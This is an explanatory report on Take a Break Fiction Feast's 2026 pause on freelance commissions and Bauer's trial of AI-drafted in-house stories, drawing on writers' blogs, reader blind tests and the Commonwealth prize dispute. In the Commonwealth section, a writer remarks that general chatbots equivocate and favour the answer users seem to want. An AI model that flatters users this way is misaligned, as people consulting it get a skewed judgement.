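# Take a Break Fiction Feast's 2026 pause on buying stories and its use of AI

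## The magazine and how it bought stories up to 2023

Bauer Media publishes *Take a Break Fiction Feast*, a British monthly of short stories for women. In June 2026 it told the magazine's regular writers that it was pausing commissions. In this report, a commission is any purchase of a story from a freelance writer. On 1 July Bauer told the writers that its editorial team had begun using AI tools for the stories it produced in house.

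A language model is an AI system, trained on large amounts of text, that writes new text in response to instructions. It works by repeatedly predicting which word or part of a word is likely to come next, and it can write a thousand-word story in seconds. Bauer did not name the tools in its July message, which Brooker (2026) quotes in *Take a Break fiction magazine pauses commissions and starts using AI* for the trade title Press Gazette, but software that drafts fiction is almost always of this kind.

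By then, Bauer had been changing how it paid for fiction for almost ten years. Most of what outsiders know about those changes comes from Womagwriter, a blog that the novelist and short-story writer Patsy Collins runs for writers of womag fiction (their term for stories in women's magazines). Collins often prints editors' emails in full, and those are good evidence. The comments under her posts are individual writers' recollections, and one of her most important reports relies on an unnamed source.

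### A monthly of short stories

*Fiction Feast* is an offshoot of *Take a Break*, Bauer's weekly. It costs £3.50 in shops, while subscribers get three issues for £5 and then pay £14.99 for six. It prints puzzles as well as fiction, and the July 2026 issue had 29 stories. Brooker doesn't give its circulation or launch date. A reader who signed as Michael, commenting under Collins (2026), *Reply from TAB FF*, remembered discovering the magazine in 1998, which would make it at least 28 years old.

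ICPL's library catalogue entry, *Take a Break Fiction Feast* (2023), names the publisher as H Bauer Publishing Limited and recommends the stories to anyone who wants to put their feet up. Readly's digital newsstand blurb, *Take a Break Fiction Feast*, promises love stories, family tales, spine-chillers and twists, all "written by readers like you". That seems true of at least some contributors, such as Julie Phillips, who was a subscriber. Another writer, Michael, took up writing because of the magazine but was never published in it.

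Stories run from 700 to 3,000 words, according to Womagwriter's *Submission guidelines database*, which Collins updated in December 2025. A contributor who comments as Sharon put the one-page stories at 800 to 900 words and said the longer ones had "twisty, meaty plots". Another contributor, Eirin, wrote mainly comedies. Linda Lewis sold the magazine a reworking of *A Christmas Carol* in 2016, according to her guest post on the same blog page as Johnson's *Guest post by womagwriter Sue Johnson* (2016).

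The parent weekly's guidelines for authors, which writeroundthecorner (2010) reproduced, give a fuller idea of the publisher's taste, though they are some years older than the events here and did not apply to *Fiction Feast*. The weekly wanted contemporary stories of about 1,000 words for women from their mid-twenties upwards, normally in the third person, with a strong plot and a twist. It did not want boy-meets-girl romance, historical settings, science fiction or stories told by animals. The guidelines also listed worn-out endings, such as the heroine who turns out to be a cat, or the horrible motorist whose victim turns out to be his or her new boss. Writers were to test a twist by imagining the story as a film and asking whether the surprise would still work. This test excludes twists that depend on the narrator withholding something every character already knows.

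### From submission to payment

Womag writers mostly work on speculation, finishing a story before they offer it to a magazine and trying another if it is turned down. Phillips made her first sale to *Fiction Feast* in December 2016, with a story that *Woman's Weekly* had rejected, after submitting to *Take a Break* on and off for eight years. From late 2016 the magazine asked for a short synopsis under the title, partly to help its illustrators. Writers had to submit seasonal stories early, and Collins's own rule was at least six months ahead.

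Writers could wait months for a decision. In the comments on Patsy Collins's *Over to you* (2018), one contributor reported a sale in April of a story sent the previous August. Collins advised writers to check after about four months, because the magazine did not acknowledge submissions and a story could have been lost.

In 2018 a contributor named Linda noticed that *Fiction Feast* seemed to have gone back to paying on publication, after a period of paying on acceptance. Acceptance did not guarantee publication either. In June 2026 Collins still had accepted stories that the magazine had not used, one of them from 2024. When she asked about such cases, she was told that the magazine would pay for what it published and that writers could sell the rest elsewhere. She printed this answer in a post just before Womagwriter's *A good excuse* (2026). By contrast, *The People's Friend*, a weekly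 from the Dundee publisher DC Thomson, pays on acceptance. Andrew Shaw, who edits fiction for *Woman's Weekly*, told Womagwriter (2022) that he accepts a story only once he has found a place for it in the schedule.

According to the December 2025 version of Collins's database, *Fiction Feast* pays £75 for a one-page story and £25 for each further page, so a four-page story earns £150. The rate may have been different in 2023. If Sharon's estimate of the one-page length is right, one-page stories earn about 9p a word, and longer ones earn less per word.

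Those fees are ordinary for the trade. In a June 2023 round-up, the womag writer Sharon Boothroyd listed what other magazines were paying. Her list is on the same page as Womagwriter's *Over To You* (2023). The table combines it with Collins's published notes on rights.

| Magazine | Length in words | Fee per story | Does the publisher take all rights? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Woman's Weekly* | 800 or about 1,750 | from £75 | Yes |
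| *Best of Woman's Weekly* fiction monthly | 750 or 1,500 | £75 or £150 | Yes |
| *The People's Friend* | 1,000 upwards | £80 to £110 | No |
| *Yours* (Bauer) | 950 | £100 | No, but extensive rights |
| *Your Cat* | up to 1,500 | £100 | Not stated |
| *Ireland's Own* | up to 2,300 | about £40 to £50 | No |
| *Fiction Feast* (Bauer), 2025 rate | 700 to 3,000 | £75, plus £25 per further page | No, since 2022 |

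*The People's Friend* pays writers according to how many stories it has bought from them, regardless of length. Its *Fiction Ed's Blog* gives a starting rate of £80, rising in two steps to £110. The magazine's fiction editor, Lucy Crichton, told Collins that each step takes six paid stories, so a writer reaches the top rate with the thirteenth. The only high-paying market on Boothroyd's list was the American magazine *Woman's World*, which paid roughly £250 to £500 and took all rights.

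For years *Fiction Feast* bought stories on what its staff called an "FBSR basis", short for first British serial rights. This gave the magazine the right to be the first periodical in Britain to print a story. The writer kept all other rights and could sell the story again abroad or put it in a book. Collins has published twenty themed collections of short stories.

Publication can also bring in a later, smaller payment through the Authors' Licensing and Collecting Society (ALCS), which collects money for secondary uses of published work, such as photocopying, and shares it among writers who register what they have published. Writers can claim only if they know where a story appeared. When *Fiction Feast* printed one of Collins's stories under another author's name in 2023, ALCS agreed that she could still claim for it, and the magazine later apologised and paid her. Reprints are harder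 to track. Vivienne Moles, another womag writer, described searching for her name in PressReader, an online newspaper and magazine library, to find where publishers had reused her work. *Yours* at one time printed stories without a byline, which such a search would miss.

### Fewer buyers and a closed list

The number of magazines buying this fiction had been falling for a long time. In *Where Has All The Fiction Gone?*, Crichton recalled that in the 1980s there were many more women's magazines, and that teenage magazines ran stories too. When she wrote, around the 150th anniversary of *The People's Friend*, only about half a dozen mainstream British women's magazines still took unsolicited stories, a count she got from Collins's blog. She suggested that readers had moved away from print and that cost might have played a part, since her own magazine, which publishes more than 600 stories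 a year, needs a dedicated team to read and illustrate them.

Writers, though, were plentiful. In November 2016 Collins polled her blog's readers, and 130 of the 207 who answered had already published womag fiction. On 22 December she passed on an email from *Take a Break* asking writers to send no more stories until its staff had cleared a backlog. Submissions would reopen in the new year, by email and only for writers on a preferred list. Phillips had made her first sale about two weeks earlier.

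This arrangement, in which a magazine considers stories only from writers it has already approved, is called a closed list. *My Weekly*, another DC Thomson title, had one by August 2010, also because it had more stories than it could read. *Fiction Feast*'s closed list began as a way to clear a backlog and became permanent. Writers who started in 2019 found it closed, and in June 2023 Boothroyd named *Fiction Feast*, *My Weekly* and *Best* as the three magazines she knew to have closed lists. But she also mentioned a new writer who had to fill in a pile of forms for *Fiction Feast* in 2022, which suggests that the magazine accepted at least one newcomer.

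A closed list saves reading time but may also reduce sales. In a comment on Collins's June 2026 post, Liz, a writer who began in 2019, argued that people who cannot submit to a magazine have no reason to study it, and that their friends and family have no reason to buy it. She had never bothered to buy *Fiction Feast* herself. Collins agreed that writers and their relatives buy magazines for such reasons, but did not know what share of sales they account for and wondered whether the publishers knew.

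### The dispute over all rights

On 2 June 2020 Helen Stables of *Fiction Feast* emailed Collins about new terms, and Collins published the message the same day on Womagwriter (2020). From the tenth issue of that year, due out in September, *Fiction Feast* and *Take a Break Monthly* would buy stories only on all-rights contracts. Stories already commissioned would stay on the old terms. Stables said the change brought *Take a Break* fiction into line with "all other Bauer UK arrangements".

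An all-rights contract gives the publisher every right in a story. The publisher can reprint it without paying again, sell it on, turn it into a film or an audiobook, and change the author's name, while the writer can never use it again. Collins warned her readers that these rights belong to the company, so they do not return to the writer when an editor leaves or a magazine closes. They normally last for the whole term of copyright, which runs long past the author's death.

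Collins refused. She told Stables that a contract could let Bauer use a story many times and in many formats without stopping the writer from reusing it too. Two days later she noted that the July issue had two of her stories, and that they would be her last there unless Bauer reconsidered.

Della Galton, a novelist who also wrote for women's magazines, argued against signing in a guest post. She said that writers who sold a story outright gave up later income from it. Oxford University Press had recently paid her a very good fee to use a story in an educational course, and another publisher was including her stories in an anthology for people learning English. She could not have made either deal with stories she had sold outright. She also wrote that if enough writers signed, magazines would build up stocks of fiction they owned and have no reason to pay for new stories. She answered the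 usual objection, that only successful authors can afford to refuse, by saying that she had taken a cleaning job when she stopped selling to *Woman's Weekly* over the same issue, and had now added an invoicing job because of *Take a Break*.

Bauer's position was less uniform than Stables's email implied. *Yours*, another Bauer magazine, had just dropped its demand for all rights after Collins and others asked it to reconsider, though it still took extensive ones. *Fiction Feast* kept its demand for longer, but according to Collins's database it does not take all rights in stories published after March 2022, so the strict terms lasted about a year and a half. Bauer's reasons for the change are not on record.

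Collins very probably went back because the terms had changed. In October 2022 she was still refusing to sell to *Woman's Weekly* because it took all rights. By February 2023 she had an acceptance from *Take a Break*, and by June *Fiction Feast* was printing her work again. She does not state the connection explicitly in those posts, but it fits everything she had said about her conditions.

### Reprints before AI

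Bauer kept the stories it had bought in the meantime. If the issues from September 2020 to March 2022 contained roughly as many stories as the July 2026 issue, the company came to own several hundred outright.

Such a stock makes pages cheaper to fill. *Fiction Feast* pays £100 for a new two-page story, and somebody has to read it and all the stories it was chosen over. A story the publisher already owns incurs no fee, and because an editor has already chosen and corrected it, it needs only layout and perhaps a picture. Using reprints instead of twenty-nine new stories saves at least £2,175 in fees, even if each new story would have filled only one page.

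A publisher does not need all rights to reprint a story without paying again. A clause that permits reuse is enough. Under *Writers' Rights At "The People's Friend"*, for example, authors keep their copyright and the magazine may run their work again. An all-rights contract also bars the writer from any other use of the story. Bauer's retreat in 2022 therefore gave writers back their resale and book rights, but it could leave free reprints in place, and apparently did. In June 2023 Boothroyd reported that *Fate & Fortune*, a sister monthly, sometimes reran stories from *Fiction Feast* and paid the writers nothing. She thought the same happened in the British *That's Life!*, and she also reported reprints in the Australian weekly of that name. Among rival magazines, *Woman* reran stories from *Woman's Weekly* without a further fee, and the monthly *Best of Woman's Weekly*, which had once consisted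 entirely of new stories, was by then mostly reprints.

Loyal readers may have already seen a reprinted story. Michael, with his 28 years of *Fiction Feast*, wrote in June 2026 that he would probably cancel his subscription if the magazine turned to reprints. A story drafted by a language model avoids that problem because it is new, and it still carries no freelance fee.

Bauer's clearest move towards reprints came at *Yours*. The changes began at its spin-off, *Yours Fiction*. Collins mentioned a "temporary halt" in March 2023, and in June Boothroyd relayed the editor's message that the August issue would be the last that year and that the title's future was uncertain. The main magazine seemed safe, and on 1 July Collins told writers to keep submitting to it.

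On 28 September, after rumours that Bauer would use only previously published fiction in its magazines, Collins wrote that a source had confirmed this for *Yours*, and that Marion Clarke, its long-serving fiction editor, would lose her job. The post appears with Womagwriter's *Quick update on YOURS* (2023). Collins called the source very credible but did not name them, and she quoted no statement from Bauer. A week later, readers pointed out that the *Yours* website still carried submission guidelines, which had apparently been updated within the past few days. Collins checked again and stood by her report. Her database now lists *Yours* as closed to submissions and printing only fiction that Bauer has already bought. This shows that she never had cause to withdraw the report, but it does not independently confirm it.

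The same anonymous source believed that *Take a Break* would keep accepting new stories. This proved correct for more than two and a half years, and *Fiction Feast* was still buying from its closed list when Collins updated her database in December 2025.

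## Readers' tests of AI-written stories, 2023 to spring 2026

In August 2024, almost two years before *Fiction Feast* paused its commissions, Collins opened a discussion of AI on Womagwriter at the suggestion of the contributor Eirin. One of the first commenters asked what was to stop a magazine from generating its own stories and getting rid of most of its authors.

Nobody had a firm answer. One contributor hoped that editors' integrity would prevent an AI-written magazine, and expected sales of one to fall so far that the publisher would lose the title. Sharon called the fiction that AI was then producing "laughable". But Liz, who had worked as a book editor, said that writers would be shocked at how bad some accepted manuscripts are, and that AI's efforts were no worse than some of these. She expected AI to improve rapidly and thought it might eventually meet the demand for very formulaic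 work in popular genres.

They also disagreed about readers. One contributor's mother read about one thriller a day and probably wouldn't mind if AI had written the throwaway ones, though she would want a human author for anything more memorable. The contributor wondered if fiction would split into two tiers, and if some magazines could make a selling point of human authors. Several others said they would never read AI fiction, but two of them added "if I knew". One of the two had read a newspaper article, with photographs, by an invented author before the paper withdrew it, and had noticed nothing wrong.

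Researchers and one novelist have tested both how much people like a story when they don't know whether a person or an AI wrote it, and whether they mind once they are told. None of the tests described here used womag fiction or womag readers.

### "Not yet" at *The People's Friend*

In a blog post from about September 2023, The People's Friend, the largest buyer of womag fiction, listed reasons for writers to be cheerful, including that it did not use AI to generate stories.

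Crichton gave more detail in *AI And "The People's Friend"*, an undated post that was online by November 2024. She wrote that AI could "not yet" come up with a story the magazine would publish. She said she had been able to spot AI-generated stories so far, partly because they lacked real emotion or depth and partly because they were too tidy. This is useful evidence from an experienced editor, but she could not count any AI-generated stories she had missed.

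Crichton also wrote that her staff did not use AI to write, edit or proofread fiction, although some of the artwork they took from picture libraries was AI-generated. She made no promise about the future, and found AI's progress over the previous six months astonishing. On 16 May 2026 Womagwriter passed on a new call from the magazine for stories of every genre and length. The call didn't mention AI, but the magazine would have had little reason to ask for stories if it were generating its own.

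### Mark Lawrence's blind tests

In September 2023 the fantasy novelist Mark Lawrence (2023), in *So ... is AI writing any good?*, asked visitors to his blog to rate eight flash fiction stories about meeting a dragon, each roughly 350 words long, and guess which ones a machine had written. Kian N. Ardalan, Amy Hopkins, Mazarkis Williams and a novelist who stayed anonymous wrote four of them. ChatGPT 4, then about the best model available to the public, wrote the other four from the same prompt plus a few words about tone or setting. Two more human-written stories, by T. Frohock and T.S. Davies, arrived late, and Lawrence kept them apart from the main results.

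*AI writing results* (Lawrence, 2023) reported that each poll drew between 374 and 911 votes. Voters reached a statistically significant verdict on seven of the eight stories. They were right about five, but mistook one AI story for human work and one human story for AI. They rated a human author's story highest. AI stories came second and third, and the second-place story was the one voters had mistaken for human work.

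Five out of seven probably overstates how well the voters did. When each poll had a little over 100 votes, they had reached a verdict on only four stories and were right about three. The other verdicts depended on votes cast after Lawrence published the answers. He also let people see the running star ratings, which may have swayed them, and he noted that many of the voters were writers, who ought to do better than the general public.

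Lawrence (2025), in *So ... is AI writing any good?*, repeated the exercise in August 2025 with ChatGPT 5 and much better-known authors. Robin Hobb, Janny Wurts, Christian Cameron and Lawrence, who together have sold around 15 million books, each wrote about 350 words about a demon. ChatGPT wrote four more stories, again with minimal prompting. Lawrence had it swear and use dashes in places so that voters couldn't rely on such clues.

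This time the voters did no better than chance. According to Lawrence (2025), in *The AI vs authors results! (part 2)*, they were right about three stories, wrong about three and undecided on two. A sizeable majority correctly identified Lawrence's own story as human, but an equally definite majority wrongly attributed Wurts's to AI. One of the four authors took the test, got four out of five guesses wrong and picked two AI stories as the best.

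The AI stories also scored higher on average, and one of them came top. In that story, a demon in a plum-coloured suit asks the narrator for a coffee and then for a name spoken aloud. Lawrence recalled asking ChatGPT for little more than a fantasy story with a modern setting and "a more literary style". The size of the AI's lead is hard to determine because he published the ratings as a chart and, to spare the human authors embarrassment, did not reveal which score belonged to which of them.

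The number of voters is also a little uncertain. Lawrence counted about 3,000 votes on who wrote the first story and 1,129 on the rating of the last. PC Gamer's *Oh great, readers preferred AI-written short stories* reported 964 voters, which doesn't match either figure.

Lawrence acknowledged that the test was not scientifically rigorous and relied on people's good faith. He also said that the authors normally write long novels, while AI does best at flash fiction because its writing gets worse as the work gets longer. He chose that length deliberately, to look for the point at which AI begins to compete. He was sure that readers would have sided entirely with the humans if the test had used novellas of 20,000 words.

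The small number of stories seems at least as serious a problem. Thousands of votes can make the ratings of eight stories quite precise, but the test still compared only four stories with four others, and another set might have given the opposite result. Thing of Things' *AIs can beat human fiction writers* objected more harshly that Lawrence's own story was the only competent one of the eight and that most of the rest were atrocious, whoever had written them. On this view, the test mainly showed that people are bad at writing and judging flash fiction.

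Womag writers could take some comfort from that, since they specialise in short fiction and Lawrence's novelists did not. Several commenters wanted a rematch with practised flash writers. Another gave top marks to Wurts and Hobb because both built to an unexpected twist, and complained that the winning AI story was a collection of details with no clear meaning. That would presumably matter to a magazine that sells stories with twists. But this was one reader's opinion, and the voters as a whole put the AI story first.

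### Comparisons under controlled conditions

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) ran a much larger comparison in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*. They asked graduates of leading American creative writing programmes and three language models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) to write excerpts of up to 450 words in the style of 50 award-winning authors. Readers then saw unlabelled pairs of excerpts, one human and one AI, and chose the better one in each pair. The readers were 28 of the trained writers, who never judged their own work, and 516 college-educated members of the public.

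The models wrote under two conditions. In one, they received only a prompt with the same instructions as the human writers. In the other, the researchers first fine-tuned ChatGPT (trained it further) on the complete works of the author it was to imitate. They did this for 30 of the authors.

Chakrabarty and his co-authors report odds ratios, which make readers' preferences look stronger than percentages do. Each ratio is the odds that a reader picked the AI excerpt divided by the odds that a reader picked the human one. For writing quality under ordinary prompting, the general readers' ratio was 1.82, which means they picked the AI excerpt about 57% of the time. The trained writers' ratio was 0.13, or about 27%. The table's percentages for prompted models are converted from odds ratios in the same way, while those for fine-tuned ChatGPT are the study's own estimates.

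| Who judged, and what | AI's share of choices, prompted models | AI's share of choices, fine-tuned ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| General readers, writing quality | 57% | 70% |
| Trained writers, writing quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, likeness to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
| Trained writers, likeness to the author's style | 29% | 74% |

The split between the two groups of readers is probably the most relevant result for a magazine. An editor such as Crichton reads more like the trained writers, while magazine buyers are closer to the general readers. So even if an editor is right that prompted AI fiction is flat, customers might not reject it. However, the general readers hardly agreed with one another about writing quality. They scored 0.08 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, so the 57% is an average over very different tastes.

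The fine-tuning result bears on Liz's 2024 worry that publishers would train AI on contributors' stories and then generate similar ones for nothing. Chakrabarty and colleagues put the median cost of training a model on one author and generating 100,000 words with it at $81. That is a little less than *Fiction Feast* pays for a one-page story, although it leaves out the human work of making the output publishable. Bauer hasn't named its tools, so there is no way to tell whether they involve this kind of training.

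Chakrabarty's team used models from 2024, and Bauer could have had much better ones by June 2026. But imitating a Nobel laureate convincingly for 450 words is a different task from writing a complete story with a plot.

### Telling readers that AI wrote it

Readers in all these comparisons did not know who had written what. In *Know Your Author*, Todasco and Cesare (2026) tested the effect of telling them. They had Claude 3.7 Sonnet write two summery stories of about 200 words and showed each participant one of them. A third of the participants read that the author was J. Taylor, an American writer of short fiction. Another third read that it was Claude, an AI system, and the rest saw no author line. Each story's text was the same for all three groups, so any difference in the ratings had to come from the label.

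The researchers recruited 300 Americans online and kept 254, excluding most of the rest because they could not remember which label they had seen. Participants rated the stories from 1 to 7 on creativity, enjoyment, originality and whether they would recommend them. The average score was 4.72 with the human label, 4.52 with the AI label and 4.37 with no label, differences small enough that they could be due to chance.

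This result doesn't prove that labels don't matter. Todasco and Cesare acknowledge that their sample could detect a medium-sized effect but not a small one. A rough calculation from their published averages gives a range from a slight advantage for the AI label to a penalty of about 0.6 of a point. A penalty that large could well matter to a publisher.

The label did change how much work people thought had gone into the story. Participants guessed that J. Taylor had spent about 148 minutes on it and Claude about 6. Those who imagined more work also tended to enjoy the story more, even among people who knew it was by AI. But this is only a correlation, and enjoying a story may lead people to assume that somebody worked hard on it.

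The small average difference depended on readers' prior attitudes to AI. People who disliked AI were less willing to recommend a story labelled as AI-written than the same story labelled as human-written, but among people who liked AI this gap disappeared.

*The human-authorship halo* (2025) describes an experiment in which people and language models chose between a piece by the French writer Raymond Queneau and a GPT-4 version. They judged the pieces with no labels, with true labels and with the labels swapped. The false labels influenced the models more than the people. A publisher who asked a chatbot how readers would react to an AI byline might therefore get a misleading answer.

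### Rating one story and paying every month

None of these experiments measured whether readers would buy the stories. Todasco and Cesare paid their participants $2 for about five minutes' work, and Lawrence's voters read for free. *Fiction Feast* readers pay for every issue, and the magazine needs them to want the next month's issue too.

The texts in these tests were also only 200 to 450 words long, while the magazine's shortest stories are about 700 words.

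A monthly magazine also gives readers many stories at once, so they can more easily notice similarities. One of Lawrence's commenters pointed out that all four AI stories in the 2025 test used the word "demon" in the first sentence. Among the human stories, only Wurts's had a similar word there, "demons". The word is harmless in any one story, and someone rating a single story couldn't notice the repetition. A subscriber with 29 stories in an issue might, if the same model had written many of them from similar prompts. An editor could vary the prompts or rewrite the openings, but that would take some of the staff time that AI is supposed to save.

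Publishers can lose sales by running AI stories even if the average reader rates them as highly as human-written ones, because subscribers who object may cancel while those who don't mind pay the same as before. New buyers could make up for this if the stories are good or cheap enough to attract them. The loss depends on how many readers object and how many find out that the stories are AI-written. In Todasco and Cesare's experiment, 43 of the 300 people recruited could not correctly recall the label they had just seen, so a fair number of readers might miss a small notice in a magazine.

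Lawrence's own reaction shows the difference between judging a text and choosing to read it. He accepted that his voters had preferred the AI stories but said he would never read AI fiction for pleasure. One of his commenters disagreed, asking why anyone should care who or what wrote a book if it was good. Blind ratings don't measure how many *Fiction Feast* readers share each view. A publisher could find out by sending comparable groups of subscribers issues clearly labelled as AI-written or human-written and counting how many in each group renewed.

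### The Commonwealth prize dispute

The Commonwealth Short Story Prize names a winner for each of five regions, and the literary magazine *Granta* publishes the winning stories. In May 2026, according to Nieman Storyboard, critics accused the Caribbean winner, Jamir Nazir's "The Serpent in the Grove", of being at least partly AI-generated, and the Commonwealth Foundation, which runs the prize, was investigating.

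The writer Ian Leslie (2026) was much less cautious. In *Why Writers Should Use AI More*, published on 23 May, he said ChatGPT had almost certainly written the story. He pointed to metaphors that make no sense, repeated "not this but that" constructions and frequent use of words such as "hums" and "quiet". He conceded that human literary fiction can have all of these faults and that nobody knew for certain. He asked whether the organisers had even spoken to Nazir, and quoted no reply from Nazir himself.

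The other evidence came from Pangram, an AI detector that estimates whether a language model wrote a text. It rated the story 100% AI-generated. The company then ran the detector on the prize's winning stories back to 2012, and the detector classed all as human except one from 2025 and three from 2026, including Nazir's.

This check is more informative than a single score. If five stories won each year, more than fifty winners predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022, and the detector flagged none of them. A false alarm is therefore less likely, but the check can't show how Nazir wrote the story. Pangram also has a commercial interest in such disputes, which Leslie joked might be publicity campaigns for the company.

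*Granta*'s publisher, Sigrid Rausing, did not accept that the case was proven. In Leslie's openly mocking account, Rausing's staff put the question to the chatbot Claude, got no clear answer and took the matter no further. Leslie objected that general chatbots tend to equivocate and to favour the answer the user seems to want. The Commonwealth Foundation said it would not feed entries into an AI model because of what might happen to the authors' work. According to a news headline that Leslie reproduced, the prize was standing by its winner.

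The case gives confident readers reason to doubt their judgement whether or not the accusation is correct. If it is correct, experienced judges gave a prize to a complete AI-written story, although the trained writers in Chakrabarty's study had mostly rejected 450-word passages of prompted AI prose. If it is wrong, critics who were sure they could recognise AI style mistook Nazir's story for a machine's, as Lawrence's voters did with Wurts's.

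Authors find it equally hard to show that their work is their own. On the same day as Leslie's post, Collins told her readers on Womagwriter about a flash fiction competition that banned AI. She agreed entirely with the rule but said she would have no way to prove she had followed it. She had heard that some people now treated dashes as evidence of cheating.

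## The pause and the first AI-drafted stories, June and July 2026

In the same post of 23 May, Collins said people were still getting rejections from *Take a Break*. A first large batch had gone out by 25 April, including at least ten to Collins, some for stories she had submitted eight years earlier. On 13 June Womagwriter reported another ten at once, all for stories submitted in 2024. The magazine had already rejected some of those and printed others, and Collins had given up on some of the rest and published them elsewhere.

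Some of the rejected stories had already appeared in the magazine, so staff were probably clearing out an old inbox rather than reading the submissions. The emails were of little use to writers, who had already been told to assume a rejection after three months. In May Collins thought the exercise a waste of time. By June she had a better explanation, that people deciding a magazine's future might do some housekeeping first to see how things stood.

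### Two reasons for the pause

By 1 June rumours about *Fiction Feast* were going round, and Collins emailed the magazine to ask for a statement. At first she got only the automatic response to fiction submissions. A proper answer arrived just after eight the next morning, and she printed it in full. Bauer said it was reviewing the magazine "to ensure its long-term sustainability" and exploring "new ways of producing the magazine". It was therefore "pausing external commissioning of fiction stories for the time being", but was "not closing the door" to buying stories again and would get in touch if opportunities arose. The reply did not mention AI. It was signed "The Fiction Feast Team", the name that later appeared as the byline on the in-house stories.

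Brooker dates the announcement to 12 June, ten days later. She writes that Press Gazette "understands" that regular writers received an email that day announcing a pause, and that the email gave too many submissions as the reason and didn't mention AI. She doesn't quote the email or say who told her about it. Bauer's email of 1 July opens by reminding writers of a recent message about the pause, which partly supports her account, but it doesn't confirm the date or the reason. The decision was at least ten days old by 12 June, and Womagwriter readers could already have known about it.

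So writers heard two different reasons for the pause, which could both be true. Writers told that the magazine had too many stories would expect it to start buying again once it had used some of them, as *Take a Break* had promised when it stopped submissions to clear a backlog in December 2016. They would have less reason to wait if they were told that it was looking for new ways to produce the magazine.

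The surplus also doesn't explain why the magazine went on to make its own stories. Collins knew of other writers whose accepted stories, like hers, were still waiting for a slot, and she thought there was probably enough in stock for a few issues. A magazine with that much in stock doesn't need more. The reason Brooker reports makes more sense if the magazine had too many submissions to read, rather than too many stories to print, because an in-house story needs editing but doesn't require staff to read through submissions they will reject.

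Writers guessed at the magazine's plans in the comments under Collins's post of 2 June. Sharon expected it to become like *Best of Woman's Weekly*, with mostly reprints and a few new stories, and wondered whether to write only one-page stories for it from then on. Collins thought Bauer might instead limit how many stories each writer could send per month or quarter, as *My Weekly* did, or might not have decided yet. None of the 17 comments raised the possibility of AI, although the blog's readers had discussed it in 2024.

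### The email of 1 July

Bauer first mentioned AI to the writers in a message on 1 July. The sender said that several writers had asked what would happen to the magazine. Bauer had been reviewing how to support its long-term future. The July issue combined "some writer commissions and some in-house creations from the Fiction Feast team", so it apparently contained no reprints, or none that Bauer acknowledged.

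The sender then told the writers that Bauer had introduced "the use of AI tools exclusively for our in-house stories". The sender said this would give the editorial team more time to "focus on quality and creativity", and that Bauer would be "exploring this further in the coming weeks". The sender closed by thanking the writers for their "enormous contribution" and their kind words to the team.

"Exclusively" here means that the magazine used AI only on in-house stories, so a freelance writer's story should not have gone through it. It doesn't mean that AI had a part in every in-house story. "AI tools" is vaguer. It could cover anything from a spelling checker to software that writes the whole story, and a writer reading the email on 1 July could not have known which.

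The claim about saving time is hard to assess because Brooker doesn't say how many stories the staff wrote before July. She describes *Fiction Feast* as a mixture of work by outside writers and in-house staff. AI saves an editor drafting time only if the editor would otherwise have drafted the story. If the staff wrote few or none, the AI drafts were extra work for them, and any time they gained came from no longer reading freelance submissions.

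Brooker took the email to mean that the magazine would rely on in-house stories instead of commissioning new work. Her reading is natural but goes slightly beyond the text she quotes. Bauer did not tell the writers that the pause was permanent or when it might end. The quoted passages do not repeat the 2 June offer to contact them about future opportunities.

Bauer was probably already using AI, or planning to, when it sent the June messages. On 1 July it wrote that the July issue "has been created". Its nine in-house stories must have been drafted earlier, to allow time for layout, printing and delivery. If those steps took at least three weeks, the staff had the drafts by about 10 June. In that case, "new ways of producing the magazine" may have been a discreet reference to AI, and the 12 June email left out something its recipients would have wanted to know. But Bauer has not said when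 it began using AI, and this timing is an inference from how magazines are made.

### Nine stories by "The Fiction Feast Team"

Nine of the 29 stories in the July issue, or 31%, carried the byline "The Fiction Feast Team". Thirteen named writers supplied the other 20, so at least one of them had more than one story in the issue. The in-house share by page count could be higher or lower than 31%, depending on how long the nine stories were.

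July was also unusual because the magazine could still draw on stories it had accepted before the pause. Without new purchases, that stock could only shrink, and the magazine would then have to fill more of each issue with in-house stories or reprints, or print less fiction.

Brooker summarises three of the nine plots. In one, a woman tries to rekindle her relationship by cooking for her partner, and the meal goes wrong. In another, two neighbours bond over gardening. In the third, a woman takes up painting to help with her grief. Brooker gives only the premises, so her summaries don't show whether the stories had the twists that *Fiction Feast* promises its readers.

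Nothing about these premises suggests that a machine produced them, since human writers submit similar ones all the time. In guidelines that Womagwriter passed on that June, *The Simple Things*, a lifestyle monthly that prints one piece of flash fiction per issue, told contributors that they need not write about comfortable families who make up over crochet, hens or home cooking. It had received quite a lot of those stories lately. An editor short of time would tend to produce something of this kind, as would a language model asked for a typical women's magazine story.

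Press Gazette raised the suspicion that AI had written the stories outright. It ran several of the nine through the AI detector Pangram, which rated each of those 100% AI-generated.

### Bauer's statement

Press Gazette published Brooker's report on Friday 10 July. The report ended with a note that the publication had contacted Bauer for comment. On Monday 13 July, Press Gazette replaced the note with a two-paragraph statement from a Bauer spokesperson, under a new subheading about "first drafts". The rest of the article stayed the same, including the headline and the Pangram result near the top.

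In the statement, Bauer acknowledged for the first time that AI was writing stories, not just helping with them. The spokesperson called it a trial and said the magazine had used AI "to write first drafts of some – not all – of these stories". The editorial team still supplied the ideas, edited the stories and made every decision about what went into the magazine. The spokesperson said the trial was specific to *Fiction Feast*. Bauer did not use AI for journalism at any of its brands, the spokesperson said, because journalism depends on judgement, verification and accountability that only people can provide.

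The table compares this with what Bauer had told writers earlier.

| | Reply to Collins, 2 June | Email of 12 June, as Brooker reports it | Email of 1 July | Statement to Press Gazette, added 13 July |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reason for the pause | Review of the magazine's sustainability and new ways of producing it | Too many stories received | Refers to a review of the magazine's long-term future | None given |
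| Use of AI | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | "AI tools", for in-house stories only | First drafts of some in-house stories |
| Staff's part in the stories | Not mentioned | Not reported | "Quality and creativity" | Ideas, editing and all final decisions |
| What comes next | Possible commissions in future | Not reported | More exploring "in the coming weeks" | A trial with no stated end |

The statement is consistent with the 1 July email. In both, Bauer said that it used AI only for the in-house stories and that staff made the creative decisions. But the statement is much more specific, and Press Gazette obtained it only by asking. In its own messages to contributors, Bauer had mentioned "tools" but not the use of AI for first drafts.

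"Some – not all" is also consistent with Press Gazette's test, which covered several of the nine stories but may not have covered them all. Applied literally to the July issue, the phrase means that AI drafted between one and eight of the nine. But the spokesperson was describing a trial and may also have meant stories for later issues. Bauer did not say how many stories AI had drafted, or which ones.

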